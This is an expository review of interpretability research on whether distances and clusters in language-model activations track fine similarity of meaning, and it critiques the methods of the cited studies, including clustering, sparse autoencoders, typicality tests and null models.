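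Sakata and colleagues edited activations to test whether the models use these directions. In one edit, they subtracted the direction for France from the activation at "Paris", added the direction for Germany, and checked whether the model preferred "Germany" as the continuation. In Llama 3.1 8B, such edits worked for 67% of places but only 35% of research topics. An edit made the model treat the baseball player Hank Aaron as a soccer player, but another failed to make it treat LeBron James as a tennis player.

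The hierarchical information occupied about 150 to 250 of the models' 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions, or roughly 5%. If activations varied equally in all dimensions, these would account for about 5% of the squared distance between two items, close to the 4% (1/26) in the example of the two nouns. Real activations vary much more in some dimensions than in others, so the true share could be quite different. The relevant dimensions also tended to differ between domains, so a distance measure adjusted to suit places may not suit people.

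### Sentence meaning in DeepSeek-V3

For whole sentences, meaning along a single direction can strongly affect which activations are neighbours. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) showed this in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, using the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3. They compared sentence vectors made by joining or averaging the activations of the last few tokens, so their results don't concern single tokens within one coarse cluster.

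To isolate syntax, they averaged the vectors of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings. "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush" are one such pair. To isolate meaning, they averaged the vectors of a sentence's translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish. The sentence itself contributed to neither average. From the sentence's vector X, they then removed the component along one of these averages, S:

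X − (X · S / |S|²) S

This leaves a vector at right angles to S, so it deletes one direction and keeps everything else.

They measured the effect using nearest neighbours. Each sentence had a partner, either a paraphrase or a sentence with the same syntax. If sentence 1 was nearest to sentence 7, for example, they checked how close sentence 1's partner was to sentence 7's partner, compared with all the other partners. The score is 0 if the two sets of neighbours are unrelated and 1 if the nearest neighbours always match.

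For pairs with the same syntax, the score was above 0.7 in every layer when Acevedo and colleagues joined the tokens. For paraphrases, it was low in the early layers and high in the central ones. Removing the average of the translations greatly reduced the score for paraphrases, mainly in the central layers, while removing another sentence's average reduced it less. Removing the syntactic average similarly reduced the score for syntax. The control for syntax was less clean, because removing the average for a different syntactic pattern also had a strong effect in the central layers when they joined the tokens, which they don't explain. Removing syntax affected similarity of meaning more than removing meaning affected syntactic similarity, which changed little.

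These results support the claim that meaning lies along directions, but not the claim that overall distance hides it. Deleting the direction for meaning changed the neighbours, which would hardly have happened if that direction had contributed very little to distance. This may be because unrelated sentences differ in meaning far more than "horse" and "donkey" do. A difference that large can affect the neighbours even if finer ones can't.

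### Sparse autoencoders and typicality

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find directions without labels. It is a network that researchers train to rewrite each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Here b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a direction, and fᵢ is its strength, which is zero for most directions in any one activation. The learned directions are called latents, and a latent is active when its strength is above zero. People can often interpret individual latents, so comparing words by their active latents might reveal fine distinctions that overall distance does not show.

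Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this on typicality, which is how good an example of its category people judge something to be. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Using ratings from classic psychology experiments, they repeated a test by Chen Shani and colleagues, who had found that full activations recover the boundaries of human categories but little of the typicality within them. They put each word in a neutral sentence of the form "This is a robin." They then measured the similarity of two words as the number of latents active for both, divided by the number active for at least one. If latents 1 to 4 are active for one word and 3 to 6 for the other, the similarity is 2/6.

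Bolik and colleagues ranked the members of each category by their similarity to the category's name, then compared this ranking with people's. In their main model, Gemma 3 270M with a dictionary of about 16,000 latents, the rank correlations were scattered around zero for most categories. The latents also did no better than full activations at recovering the boundaries between categories. The latents' rankings agreed more with those from the cosine of full activations than with people's. The researchers report broadly similar patterns in models of up to 27 billion parameters.

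The active latents were also unstable. In 200 series of phrases, Bolik and colleagues added up to five adjectives to a noun, as in "yellow shovel". Typically, between 20% and 60% of the latents active on the noun alone became inactive, and the share grew with the number of adjectives. The latents for "shovel" should remain active, because a yellow shovel is still a shovel. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active in earlier layers. On the noun itself, around 80% of these had strengths near the threshold before the SAE set them to zero, so most had faded rather than turned strongly negative.

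Part of the failure may therefore come from the measure, which counts a latent that drops just below the threshold as completely inactive. Like overall distance, it also gives too much weight to irrelevant differences, because latents that record context count as much as those that distinguish birds. The fourth view predicts only that some directions track fine meaning, and these experiments didn't select any. The typicality test compared each word only with its category's name, and the test of category boundaries compared words with each other only to see whether they grouped into the right categories. The results mainly count against the idea that an SAE will reveal the right directions without further selection.

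### Information without proximity

On the fourth view, a model can contain fine distinctions in meaning that aren't reflected in its nearest neighbours. A direction that reliably separates birds from mammals is therefore not evidence that birds are closer to each other than to mammals. The model may also have the distinction even when the nearest neighbours are poor matches, so poor matches are not evidence that it is missing.

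Researchers could test this view within a single coarse cluster by fitting directions to human similarity ratings for some of its words. On the remaining words, they could then compare how well the ratings correlate with distance along those directions alone and with full distance. If only distance along the fitted directions matched the ratings, the view would be right about that cluster. If both matched equally well, the other directions would not be obscuring finer similarity of meaning.

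## What splitting a cluster into smaller ones reveals

Researchers can look for finer structure without human ratings by dividing a coarse cluster into sub-clusters and reading the words in each. The sub-clusters should group words with similar meanings if distance reflects finer similarity of meaning, and should look arbitrary if the differences inside the cluster are mostly noise. The results are hard to judge because many clustering algorithms return groups even when the data has none, and people can see a theme in almost any list of words.

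### Building clusters from single words

Agglomerative clustering starts with every vector in a cluster of its own. It merges the two clusters that are cheapest to merge, then repeats this until only one cluster is left. Under a common rule called Ward's criterion, the cost of merging clusters A and B is

cost(A, B) = n_A n_B ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / (n_A + n_B)

where n is the number of vectors in a cluster and μ is its centroid. This equals the increase in the total squared distance between the vectors and their centroids.

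Suppose four animals lie along a line, with "horse" at 0, "donkey" at 1, "squid" at 5 and "octopus" at 7. Merging "horse" with "donkey" raises the total squared distance between points and their cluster means by 0.5, the smallest increase available, so it comes first. Merging "squid" with "octopus" comes next and adds 2. Joining the two pairs then adds 30.25, and a jump that large suggests that there are two groups. The merges form a tree, like the one Elman made from his network's hidden states. A researcher can cut the tree at any height, and every small cluster lies wholly inside a larger one.

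Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, applied this method to BERT's activations, one layer at a time. They cut each tree at 1,000 clusters to avoid having many clusters with over 1,000 tokens or many with fewer than five word types. Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, extended the approach to seven models, using 25,000 word types from news text with up to ten occurrences of each. They counted the clusters that had at least a 90% match with a known category, such as a part of speech, a suffix or a WordNet group.

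Between 43.6% and 72.4% of the clusters had a match, depending on the model, but many of these matches had little to do with meaning. In some models, the words in nearly half the clusters shared a string of letters. These clusters were most common in the two multilingual models, which also had the most matches overall. Sajjad and colleagues attribute this to the way these models split words into many small fragments. WordNet categories matched only 11% to 21% of clusters. Spelling and WordNet matches were most common in the lower layers, and grammatical matches in the middle and higher layers.

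Some of the clusters that matched no category are better evidence for finer meaning. One contained past, present and "-ing" forms of verbs with similar meanings. A list of parts of speech puts these forms in separate categories, so this cluster seems to reflect similarity of meaning more than grammar. Sajjad and colleagues could explain most of the unmatched clusters by combining up to three categories. That is weaker evidence, because allowing more combinations makes it easier to find one that fits.

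Both studies clustered individual occurrences of words, so one word could appear in several clusters. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024), which uses the same procedure, gives the example of "trump", whose occurrences fall into clusters reflecting different aspects of the word. Sub-clusters can therefore separate the uses of a single word as well as words with different meanings.

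### Moving to larger models

Agglomerative clustering needs the distance between every pair of vectors, so ten times as many vectors take about a hundred times as much memory. Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024), in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, needed about 450 gigabytes of memory to cluster 245,000 activations this way, but under 14 gigabytes to cluster 906,000 with k-means.

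Hawasly and colleagues also compared the quality of k-means and agglomerative clusters by counting those in which at least 95% of the words had the same part of speech. On the same 245,000 activations from BERT, 60.2% of the k-means clusters met this threshold, compared with 47.8% of the agglomerative ones. The choice of algorithm can therefore considerably change a model's apparent structure. The researchers had first trained this BERT further to label parts of speech, so these percentages don't describe an ordinary BERT. In layer 20 of Llama-2-7B, which had no such training, only 27.5% of the k-means clusters met the threshold. The score doesn't show whether the others are groups of words with related meanings but different parts of speech, or simply mixtures.

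### Two thousand clusters in Qwen

A 2026 experiment used recursive k-means to build a tree of clusters from activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The experimenter collected nearly 25 million activations from layer 20, subtracted their mean from each and scaled them all to length 1. K-means then divided a random million of these into 64 clusters, which formed the top level of the tree and included groups of nouns, verbs and place names. K-means with k = 2 split each cluster in two, using only that cluster's members, and then split the resulting halves the same way. After five rounds of splitting, there were 64 × 2⁵ = 2,048 clusters.

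The noun cluster divided much as the graded view predicts. Its first split separated physical things from social and abstract ones. The second split gave four sub-clusters, which the experimenter labelled objects, spaces, concepts and groups. The verb cluster did not divide sensibly, because "is", "was", "are" and "be" all appeared on both sides of its first split. Some other splits in the tree also put the same tokens on both sides, and some sub-clusters consisted of a single word.

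K-means with k = 2 tends to cut a cluster across its widest direction. Among the nouns, that direction seems to have separated physical from abstract things, so a difference in meaning contributed a lot to distance. Among the verbs, something other than meaning varied more, possibly the context. The split shows only that finer distinctions in meaning didn't dominate distance among the verbs, so the cluster may still contain them along directions with less variation, as the fourth view would predict.

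Within one top-level cluster, uses of the preposition "in" split into sub-clusters by context. One sub-cluster contained uses after a verb, another uses in medical text, and a third uses at the start of a sentence. This fits the next-word view, but the uses also differ in their preceding words and subject matter, so we can't tell which difference caused the split. The example still shows that a sub-cluster can be coherent without grouping different words by meaning.

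One person assigned these labels after looking at examples, and the interface ranks examples by how close they are to a cluster's centroid. Examples near the boundary between two sub-clusters are probably less clear.

### What the judge's score measures

The experimenter also ran a test that didn't rely on one person's labels. In each of 500 trials, the experimenter gave a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, two sets of 20 text snippets, with one token marked in each snippet. One set held the top 20 examples from a single cluster, and the other held one decoy from each of 20 other clusters. The model had to pick the set that came from a single cluster, and it was right about 97% of the time.

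This is good evidence that the clusters are coherent, but it hardly tests whether sibling clusters differ in meaning, because the decoys came from all the clusters. Each of the 2,048 smallest clusters has only 31 siblings under the same top-level cluster, so on average only about 0.3 of the 20 decoys would come from them. The judge could therefore recognise a cluster of object nouns just because it was all nouns, while the decoys mixed nouns, verbs, punctuation and code. Accuracy was already nearly perfect with 64 clusters, so the finer divisions had little room to improve it.

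To test two sub-clusters with the same parent, the judge could study ten labelled examples from each and then sort new ones. If the sub-clusters differed only by noise, it would sort about half of the new examples correctly. The new examples should contain words that don't appear in the labelled ones, so that the judge can't sort them by recognising repeated words.

The judge's accuracy was about 79% when latents from a sparse autoencoder replaced the clusters. This comparison is unfair to the autoencoder because the 20 examples for each latent came from only about 39 candidates on average, while those for each cluster at the top level of the tree were the best of about 161,000. A latent's top 20 were therefore about half of its examples, and many were weak.

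Finally, the experimenter tested whether the clusters affect what the model writes by replacing activations with ones based on cluster centroids. One prompt ended in "import java", which the model normally continued with another Java library from the same family. The experimenter replaced the last token's activation with a vector in the direction of another cluster's centroid, keeping the original distance from the overall mean. That cluster mostly held the token "org" in similar lines of code, and the model continued with a library whose name starts with "org". In another example, using the centroid for sentence-ending full stops made the model start a new sentence after "was".

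These two cases show that a centroid can contain enough information to change the next token. But in both, the replacement came from a very different cluster, so they provide little evidence about the differences between sibling sub-clusters. A closer test would replace an activation with the centroid of its own sub-cluster, then with a sibling's, and compare the effects. If the differences between siblings affect the model's predictions, the sibling's centroid should change them more.

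### From three word classes to thirty groups

Immertreu, Schilling and colleagues (2026) used words with known parts of speech, which makes the coarse clusters easier to check. In *Word Class Representations Spontaneously Emerge from Successor Representations Trained on Natural Language*, they trained a network on 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text. The network received one word at a time, without context, and predicted a weighted distribution over the words that would follow it, called a successor representation. The weight is multiplied by a factor γ with each further step. At γ = 0.2, the setting for the main results, the next word has 80% of the total weight and the one after it has 16%.

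Immertreu and colleagues clustered the network's predicted distributions for the 200 most frequent nouns, the 200 most frequent verbs and the 200 most frequent adjectives. With three clusters, the groups largely matched the parts of speech. Adjectives made up 89% of one cluster, verbs 91% of another and nouns 85% of the third.

They summarised this match with the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which compares two ways of grouping the same items. It counts the pairs of items that both groupings put together, then corrects for chance:

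ARI = (P − E) / (M − E)

P is the number of such pairs, E is the number expected by chance for groups of these sizes, and M is the number of pairs that share a group, averaged over the two groupings. The index is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random groupings. With three clusters, the index was 0.66.

With 30 clusters, many of the groups had a recognisable theme:

| Theme | Words in the cluster |
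|---|---|
| Order | first, second, third, next, last, final and others |
| Colour and other fixed properties | white, black, yellow, dark, dead, male, female |
| Winning | won, win, winning, scored |
| Units | feet, km, ft, mph, miles, mm, route and others |
| Motion and change | moved, returned, fell, launched, killed, suffered and many others |

The full lists also include less tidy groups, such as one of "get", "got", "t", "way" and "do" and another that combines "addition", "responsible" and "prime". Immertreu and colleagues named the themes by looking at the words, so the names are hypotheses about the clusters, not measurements of how similar the words are.

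The ARI can't measure the quality of these finer groups when the labels are parts of speech. Suppose the 600 words split into clusters of 20, ten for each part of speech, and no cluster mixes parts of speech. Then P is 5,700, E is about 1,894 and M is 32,700, so the ARI is only 0.12. It would be the same whether those clusters followed meaning or divided each part of speech at random. The ARI fell steeply as Immertreu and colleagues increased the number of clusters, but that doesn't show whether the finer groups follow meaning. Scoring them would require labels for finer categories, or human ratings of how similar the words are.

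### Why this supports shared use more than shared meaning

The experiment can't easily show whether distance reflects meaning or likely next words. The vectors that Immertreu and colleagues clustered are predictions, and the next word makes up 80% of their target, so words with similar next words are close almost by construction. One of the 30 clusters contains "able", "unable", "wanted", "failed", "forced" and "order", which differ in meaning and part of speech but are all often followed by "to".

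Numbers are an even clearer example. In a larger sample of words divided into 120 clusters, the integers from 0 to 31 formed one group, and those from about 32 to 110 formed another. 31 and 32 are nearly equal, but only 31 can be a day of the month. The network predicted month names after the smaller numbers but not after the larger ones. Someone who thinks meaning is use could count this as a difference in meaning, but people rating the similarity of two numbers probably wouldn't.

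The network's vocabulary contained only the 20,000 most frequent tokens. Immertreu and colleagues replaced all remaining words with tags for their parts of speech, such as "unknown noun", so the network learnt to predict grammatical labels along with ordinary words. This may have made the three main classes easier to recover. It can't directly explain a group of colours or units, since the tags don't distinguish them from other adjectives or nouns.

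A two-dimensional map of the same 600 words showed no grouping by part of speech before training, so training produced the coarse classes. However, this result concerns a small network's predictions for isolated words. A language model's hidden states also reflect context, which may make similar groups harder to find.

### Clusters as peaks of density

Clustering methods that look for peaks of density don't require choosing the number of clusters in advance. They treat a cluster as a region crowded with activations, separated from other such regions by emptier space. Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) used such a method on Llama and Mistral models in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*.

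The method first estimates the data's intrinsic dimension d, the number of directions in which the points vary locally. In d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows roughly as rᵈ. If a point's 32nd nearest neighbour is 7% further away than its 16th, then a radius 1.07 times as large holds twice as many points, so d is about 10. The density around each point is then

ρ = k / (N V)

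where N is the total number of points and V is the volume of a d-dimensional ball that reaches to the k-th nearest neighbour. Doimo and colleagues used k = 16.

The method treats every local maximum, or peak, of the density as a possible cluster and assigns the surrounding points to it. It then finds the saddle, the point of highest density on the border between two neighbouring clusters. If the density at either peak isn't significantly higher than at the saddle, the method merges the two clusters. It repeats this until every remaining peak passes the test. Chance variations in density can produce many small peaks, and the test should remove most of them. Unlike k-means, the method can return a single cluster if the density has only one peak.

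Doimo and colleagues applied it to 9,181 multiple-choice questions from 57 school and university subjects, using the activation at the last token of each prompt. These activations all come from the same position in similar prompts, so they resemble the contents of one coarse cluster more than a sample of the vocabulary. When each prompt included five solved examples, the clusters in an early layer of Llama-3-8B matched the subjects with an ARI of 0.82. In 75 of the 77 clusters, more than 80% of the questions came from one subject. Related subjects were also close together in the tree of clusters. For example, medicine was near biology, and mathematics was near physics and chemistry.

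Without solved examples, the ARI was below 0.27, which suggests that shared text may explain part of the result. The pool of examples had only five per subject, so if each question came with examples from its own subject, as is usual with this test, all the prompts on a subject shared the same five. An activation could then reflect that shared text without reflecting the subject itself. Shared examples can't fully explain why related subjects were close, because each subject had different examples, although those of related subjects may have had vocabulary in common. A useful control would give every question a different set of examples.

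After about the middle of Llama-3-8B, the number of clusters fell to between 10 and 20, and their match with the subjects weakened. When Doimo and colleagues trained the model further on such questions, the activations in the later layers formed a few large clusters, and typically over 90% of the activations in each had the same answer letter. Two questions on quite different subjects can therefore be close in these layers because the model is about to answer "B" to both, as the next-word view predicts.

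Density is hard to estimate in many dimensions. Doimo and colleagues report intrinsic dimensions between 4 and 22, and cite work in which density estimates were reliable up to about 15 to 20. The method may therefore miss fine peaks in layers where activations vary in more directions. A lack of peaks also isn't evidence against graded similarity, because words could be spread evenly from "horse" to "squid" in exact order of similarity.

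### K-means on a structureless cloud

A common objection to k-means is that it divides any set of points, even one with no groups in it. Suppose the members of a cluster vary along one line and follow a normal distribution, with most of them near the middle and no gap. K-means with k = 2 splits them at the mean, and the two centroids account for 2/π, or 64%, of the variance. The centroids are 1.6 standard deviations apart, so the two halves look well separated if one compares only their centroids.

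A null model shows what score to expect from data with no separate groups. For a split inside a coarse cluster, one could generate artificial vectors from a normal distribution with the cluster's mean and covariance, then run k-means on these too. The artificial vectors would be spread out by about the same amount in each direction as the real ones, but they would not form separate groups. If the real split accounted for no more variance than the artificial one, it would not be evidence that the sub-clusters are distinct.

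A split in real data that beats this null model still needn't reflect distinct groups. If the points were spread evenly along a line, with no gap, the cut would account for 75% of the variance, compared with 64% for a normal distribution. For two tight groups far apart, the figure would be close to 100%. These percentages apply only to the direction of the cut. In a round cloud with 3,000 dimensions, the same cut accounts for only about 0.02% of the total variance. A split can therefore reflect a real distinction even if it accounts for a tiny share of the total, and interpreting that share requires the null model.

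Another null model is an untrained copy of the network, but neither Elman's experiment nor the Qwen experiment included one. The Qwen experimenter lists this comparison as work still to do, along with a test of whether the clusters are stable.

The objection applies more strongly to claims about distinct sub-classes than to the claim that distance reflects meaning. Suppose the animals in a cluster were arranged by size, from "mouse" to "elephant". K-means would split them at an arbitrary point, but the animals on one side would still be smaller than those on the other, and distance would reflect similarity of size. Evidence for the graded view must show that positions within the cluster follow meaning, but it need not show gaps between groups.

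### Stability and new data

If a split reflects something real, it should reappear when one repeats the clustering on a new sample. In a round, structureless cloud, no direction is better than any other, so k-means may cut in a different direction each time, and two cuts at right angles have an ARI of about 0. But if the cloud is much longer in one direction, k-means will cut across that direction nearly every time, even if there is no gap. Stability helps to rule out arbitrary cuts, but it doesn't establish that there are separate groups.

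Immertreu and colleagues looked for groups that remain stable as the number of clusters changes. They ran k-means 240 times, with ten random starts for each prime number of clusters from 3 to 97, and recorded how often each pair of words shared a cluster. They then used agglomerative clustering to build a tree from these frequencies. They repeated this with a method that fits overlapping, ellipse-shaped clusters. The two methods gave similar results for a few large clusters but differed more on finer divisions. Immertreu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no principled way to choose the number of clusters.

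*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) measured the stability of individual regions. Its method divides activations into regions using a distance threshold. It centres the activations, scales them to length 1, measures the distances between many pairs, and sets the threshold at a low percentile of those distances. It then goes through the activations one at a time. If the nearest exemplar (an earlier activation that represents a region) is within the threshold, the activation joins that region. Otherwise it becomes the exemplar of a new region. The process ends when a whole batch, usually of 16,384 activations, produces no new exemplar.

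This method gives a broad cluster many regions and a tight cluster few, whereas recursive k-means splits both into the same number. But its regions depend on the order of the data. With the four animals above and a threshold of 4.5, starting from "horse" sensibly groups "horse" with "donkey" and "squid" with "octopus". Starting from "donkey" groups "squid" with "donkey" and "horse", because "squid" is only 4 away from "donkey", and leaves "octopus" alone.

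Rumbelow built dictionaries of regions from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using five orders of the same data at each of three thresholds. These gave averages of about 300, 1,200 and 4,900 regions. An algorithm then paired the regions of each two dictionaries so that the cosines between their mean vectors were as high as possible overall. A simple score predicted which regions would reappear:

D = log₁₀(n c²)

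where n is the number of activations in a region and c is their coherence, which is 1 if they all point the same way and lower if they spread out. In the fifth of regions with the highest scores, the average cosine between partners was 0.80 to 0.83. In the fifth with the lowest, it was 0.59 to 0.62.

A cosine of 0.81 corresponds to an angle of about 36 degrees, so even the best regions moved noticeably when the order changed. These figures are hard to judge without a null model, because choosing the best partner among thousands of regions raises the cosine even in data with no structure. The score is still a useful warning that a small region with varied members may look meaningful in one dictionary and be absent from the next.

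One can detect splits that fit chance patterns in the sample by learning the centroids from some documents and measuring how well they fit activations from others. Pereira and colleagues did something similar with their noun clusters. But this check can still miss arbitrary splits, because a cut through a structureless cloud fits a new sample from the same cloud just as well.

Testing the meaning of a split on new words is more informative. If k-means separates physical from abstract nouns, one could learn the split from half of the nouns, assign the rest to the nearer centroid, and compare those assignments with people's ratings of how concrete the words are. The Qwen experiment learnt centroids from a million activations and used them to assign all 25 million. Most of the activations were therefore new, but many came from words already represented in the first million, and the experimenter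 didn't compare the assignments with ratings.

### How finer divisions can go wrong

Finer clusters don't always reveal finer meaning, as Rumbelow demonstrated with 300 artificial prompts such as "40 (blue) red". Each prompt contains a number, a colour in brackets and a different final colour. With red, blue and yellow, there are six ordered pairs of colours and 50 prompts for each. Rumbelow divided the activations at the last token using different thresholds and compared the regions with the colours, using the ARI:

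| Number of regions | Match with the pair of colours | Match with the final colour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| 7 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| 9 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| 29 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The division into three regions followed the final colour exactly. The division into seven also separated prompts almost perfectly by the colour in brackets, but the division into 29 matched the colour pairs much less closely. Prompts with the same colour pair differ only in their number, so any split within a pair must either depend on the number or be arbitrary.

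The split into pairs is real, but it reflects a difference in context rather than a finer meaning of "red". The activations at "red" separated according to whether "blue" or "yellow" had come before. Sub-clusters of single occurrences in ordinary text may also separate by context, which is another reason to average each word's activations before clustering.

The best number of regions also depends on the distinction one wants to find. Three regions give the best match for the final colour, and seven for the pair. Rumbelow notes that a property that always stays in the background might appear only in a division too fine for anyone to read. Failing to find a distinction at one level is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

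### Comparing neighbours directly

One can avoid cluster boundaries altogether by comparing nearest neighbours. Neighbourhood overlap takes the k nearest neighbours of each item in two representations, A and B, and calculates the average share that they have in common:

overlap = (1/N) Σ |A_k(i) ∩ B_k(i)| / k

Here N is the number of items, and A_k(i) and B_k(i) are the sets of item i's k nearest neighbours in each representation. If the three nearest neighbours of "horse" are "donkey", "pony" and "cow" in one representation and "donkey", "pony" and "saddle" in the other, its overlap is 2/3.

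Doimo and colleagues used this measure to see where further training changed a model's activations. In Llama-3-8B, the overlap between activations before and after this training fell from about 0.5 to 0.3 between layers 13 and 17, so most of the change was in the second half of the model. Acevedo and colleagues' neighbour score for DeepSeek-V3 is a related measure.

The same measure could compare a model's activations with human judgments, by letting B contain the words that people rate as most similar. Coarse clusters could then inflate the overlap, just as they inflate a correlation over all pairs. Suppose there are 6,400 words in 64 clusters of 100, and k is 10. Two unrelated random arrangements would have an overlap of about 0.16%. If both representations kept the same 64 clusters but arranged the words inside them at random, the overlap would be about 10%, although neither would have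 any finer structure. Only an overlap clearly above 10% would therefore show that the two representations agree on which words within a cluster are most alike.

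## Tests inside categories against human ratings and model behaviour

Independent human ratings are better evidence than the themes someone sees in a sub-cluster. For decades, psychologists have asked people how typical a robin is of birds, or how alike two words are. Few studies have compared such ratings with distances inside a single coarse cluster. Several have made similar comparisons, but their results vary widely because they measure different things.

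### Typicality in more than 40 models

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitised three sets of typicality ratings from the 1970s, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories such as birds, furniture and clothing. They compared the ratings with vectors from more than 40 models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. They could not test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because the test requires access to a model's vectors.

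They first checked whether the models' vectors separate the categories. They took each item's static embedding, and its activations at every layer in the sentence "This is a robin." They then ran k-means with as many clusters as there were human categories and measured the match with adjusted mutual information (AMI). It works like the adjusted Rand index, on the same scale, but counts shared information instead of pairs:

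AMI = (I − E) / (H − E)

where I is the number of bits that an item's cluster gives about its category, E is the number expected by chance, and H is the average entropy of the two groupings. The average AMI was about 0.45 for static embeddings and 0.55 for each model's best layer. BERT-large, with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60.

The figure of 0.45 is doubtful because the paper's table of static results has much lower values. BERT-large scores between 0.16 and 0.27 on the three sets, and Llama 3.1 8B never exceeds 0.04. The table is doubtful too, because it includes negative values for normalised mutual information, which can't be negative. The models probably separate the categories better than chance, but it is unclear how much better they do with static embeddings.

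Shani and colleagues then tested typicality by measuring the cosine between each item and the name of its category, such as "robin" and "bird". More typical items should have higher cosines. These are some of the rank correlations with human ratings:

| Vectors | 48 items (1973) | 552 items (1975) | 449 items (1978) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large, static | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
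| BERT-large, best layer | −0.12 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, static | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, best layer | −0.10 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Phi-2, static | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Phi-2, best layer | 0.33 | 0.14 | −0.03 |

The "best layer" here is the one that best separated the categories. BERT's often-quoted score of 0.38 comes from the smallest set. Most decoders (models that generate text left to right) scored below 0.15 with static embeddings.

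Shani and colleagues conclude that the layers that separate categories best do systematically worse on typicality. This is true of BERT and of the text encoders from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, but not of decoders in general. On the 552-item set, 13 of the 24 decoders with both results did better at the best layer than with static embeddings. The differences are mostly small in either direction, so there is little evidence of a trade-off in decoders.

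They also followed one model, OLMo-7B, through 57 stages of training. Its AMI rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 steps and then rose slowly until step 557,000, while the best layer moved from 29 to 23. The categories formed early and did not fade, unlike the structure in some of the small models that Zhao and colleagues trained for very long periods. But AMI concerns the boundaries between categories, so it can't show whether finer structure inside them grew or shrank.

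### Why closeness to a name is a poor test

Typicality describes how one item relates to its category, whereas the claim about distance concerns pairs of items. For example, "bird" could lie at 0 on a line, with "robin" at 1, "sparrow" at −1.1 and "penguin" at 2.9. Distances from "bird" would then rank the three correctly by typicality, but "robin" would be closer to "penguin" (1.9) than to "sparrow" (2.1).

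The reverse can also happen. If "robin" is at 1, "sparrow" at 2, "penguin" at 6 and "ostrich" at 7, the birds that are most alike are neighbours. But if "bird" is at 8, the least typical birds are closest to it. A category's name need not lie near its most typical members, because people use "bird" and "robin" in different ways. One can say "a kind of bird" but hardly "a kind of robin". Distances can therefore reflect similarity of meaning perfectly and still have a low correlation with typicality.

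Shani and colleagues seem to have pooled all the categories into a single correlation, which may also have lowered the correlations they report. On the 552-item set, their tables mark 0.084 as statistically significant but not 0.082, and the threshold for a single correlation over 552 items falls between these values. For example, three birds might have typicality scores of 7, 6 and 5 and cosines with "bird" of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, while three pieces of furniture have the same scores but cosines with "furniture" of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The rank correlation is then 1 in each category but only 0.48 over all six items, because the birds are all closer to "bird" than any of the furniture is to "furniture". Pooling can't fully explain weak results on typicality, since Bolik and colleagues ranked items within each category and still found little agreement for SAE latents.

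It is also somewhat unclear what the correlations measure. In the table captions, the comparison is with a cluster's centroid instead of the category's name, and a higher human score means a less typical item. Under that scoring, every positive correlation would mean disagreement. The word2vec results make more sense if positive values mean agreement, as in the main text.

Models can do better on typicality when researchers test their output. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work on the subject. In one study, ChatGPT's typicality ratings were comparable to those of human participants, with values of 0.60 to 0.64. In another, which used sentences such as "football is a sport", correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.24 to 0.41. These studies used different models and items from Shani and colleagues, so the figures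 aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a model can have information about typicality that the cosine with a category's name doesn't capture.

### Are models too efficient to keep fine meaning?

Shani and colleagues explain their results by arguing that language models compress categories more aggressively than people do, at the expense of fine distinctions. This resembles the view that little meaning is left inside a cluster. Their measure of efficiency is

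L = I(X; C) + β D

where lower values are better. The first term is the number of bits that a cluster label gives about which item it belongs to. For n items in clusters of sizes n_c, it equals log₂ n − (1/n) Σ n_c log₂ n_c. D is the average squared distance between an item and its cluster's centroid, and β, which they set to 1, determines how much this distance counts.

In the earlier example, "horse", "donkey", "squid" and "octopus" are at 0, 1, 5 and 7 on a line. A single cluster needs no bits but has a spread, D, of 8.19, so L is 8.19. Four clusters of one animal each need 2 bits and have no spread, so L is 2. The two natural pairs need 1 bit and have a spread of 0.625, so L is about 1.63, the best of the three.

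In every model, k-means clusters had a lower L than the human categories. But Shani and colleagues calculated both values from the model's own vectors, and k-means is designed to minimise D in those same vectors. With the same number of clusters, and apart from the effect of differences in cluster size, human categories are almost bound to have a higher L, as would any other sensible categories that k-means hadn't produced. The result is therefore weak evidence about how people represent categories or whether models lose fine meaning.

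L also depends on the scale of the vectors. If all the positions in the example were a tenth as large, D would be a hundredth as large, and L would be about 0.08 for a single cluster and 1.01 for the two pairs. Putting all four animals together would then score better, although their relative distances would be unchanged. Across 13 models, Shani and colleagues found no significant correlation between L and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning (r = −0.20).

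### Similarity ratings for pairs of words

SimLex-999 is closer to the test we want because it has human ratings for pairs of words. Both words in a pair have the same part of speech, so the gap between nouns and verbs can't produce a high correlation. In Chronis and Erk's experiments, BERT's best layer reached a correlation of 0.608 with the ratings. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.776 for Llama 3 70B. On the same pairs, FastText, a set of static word embeddings, reached 0.464.

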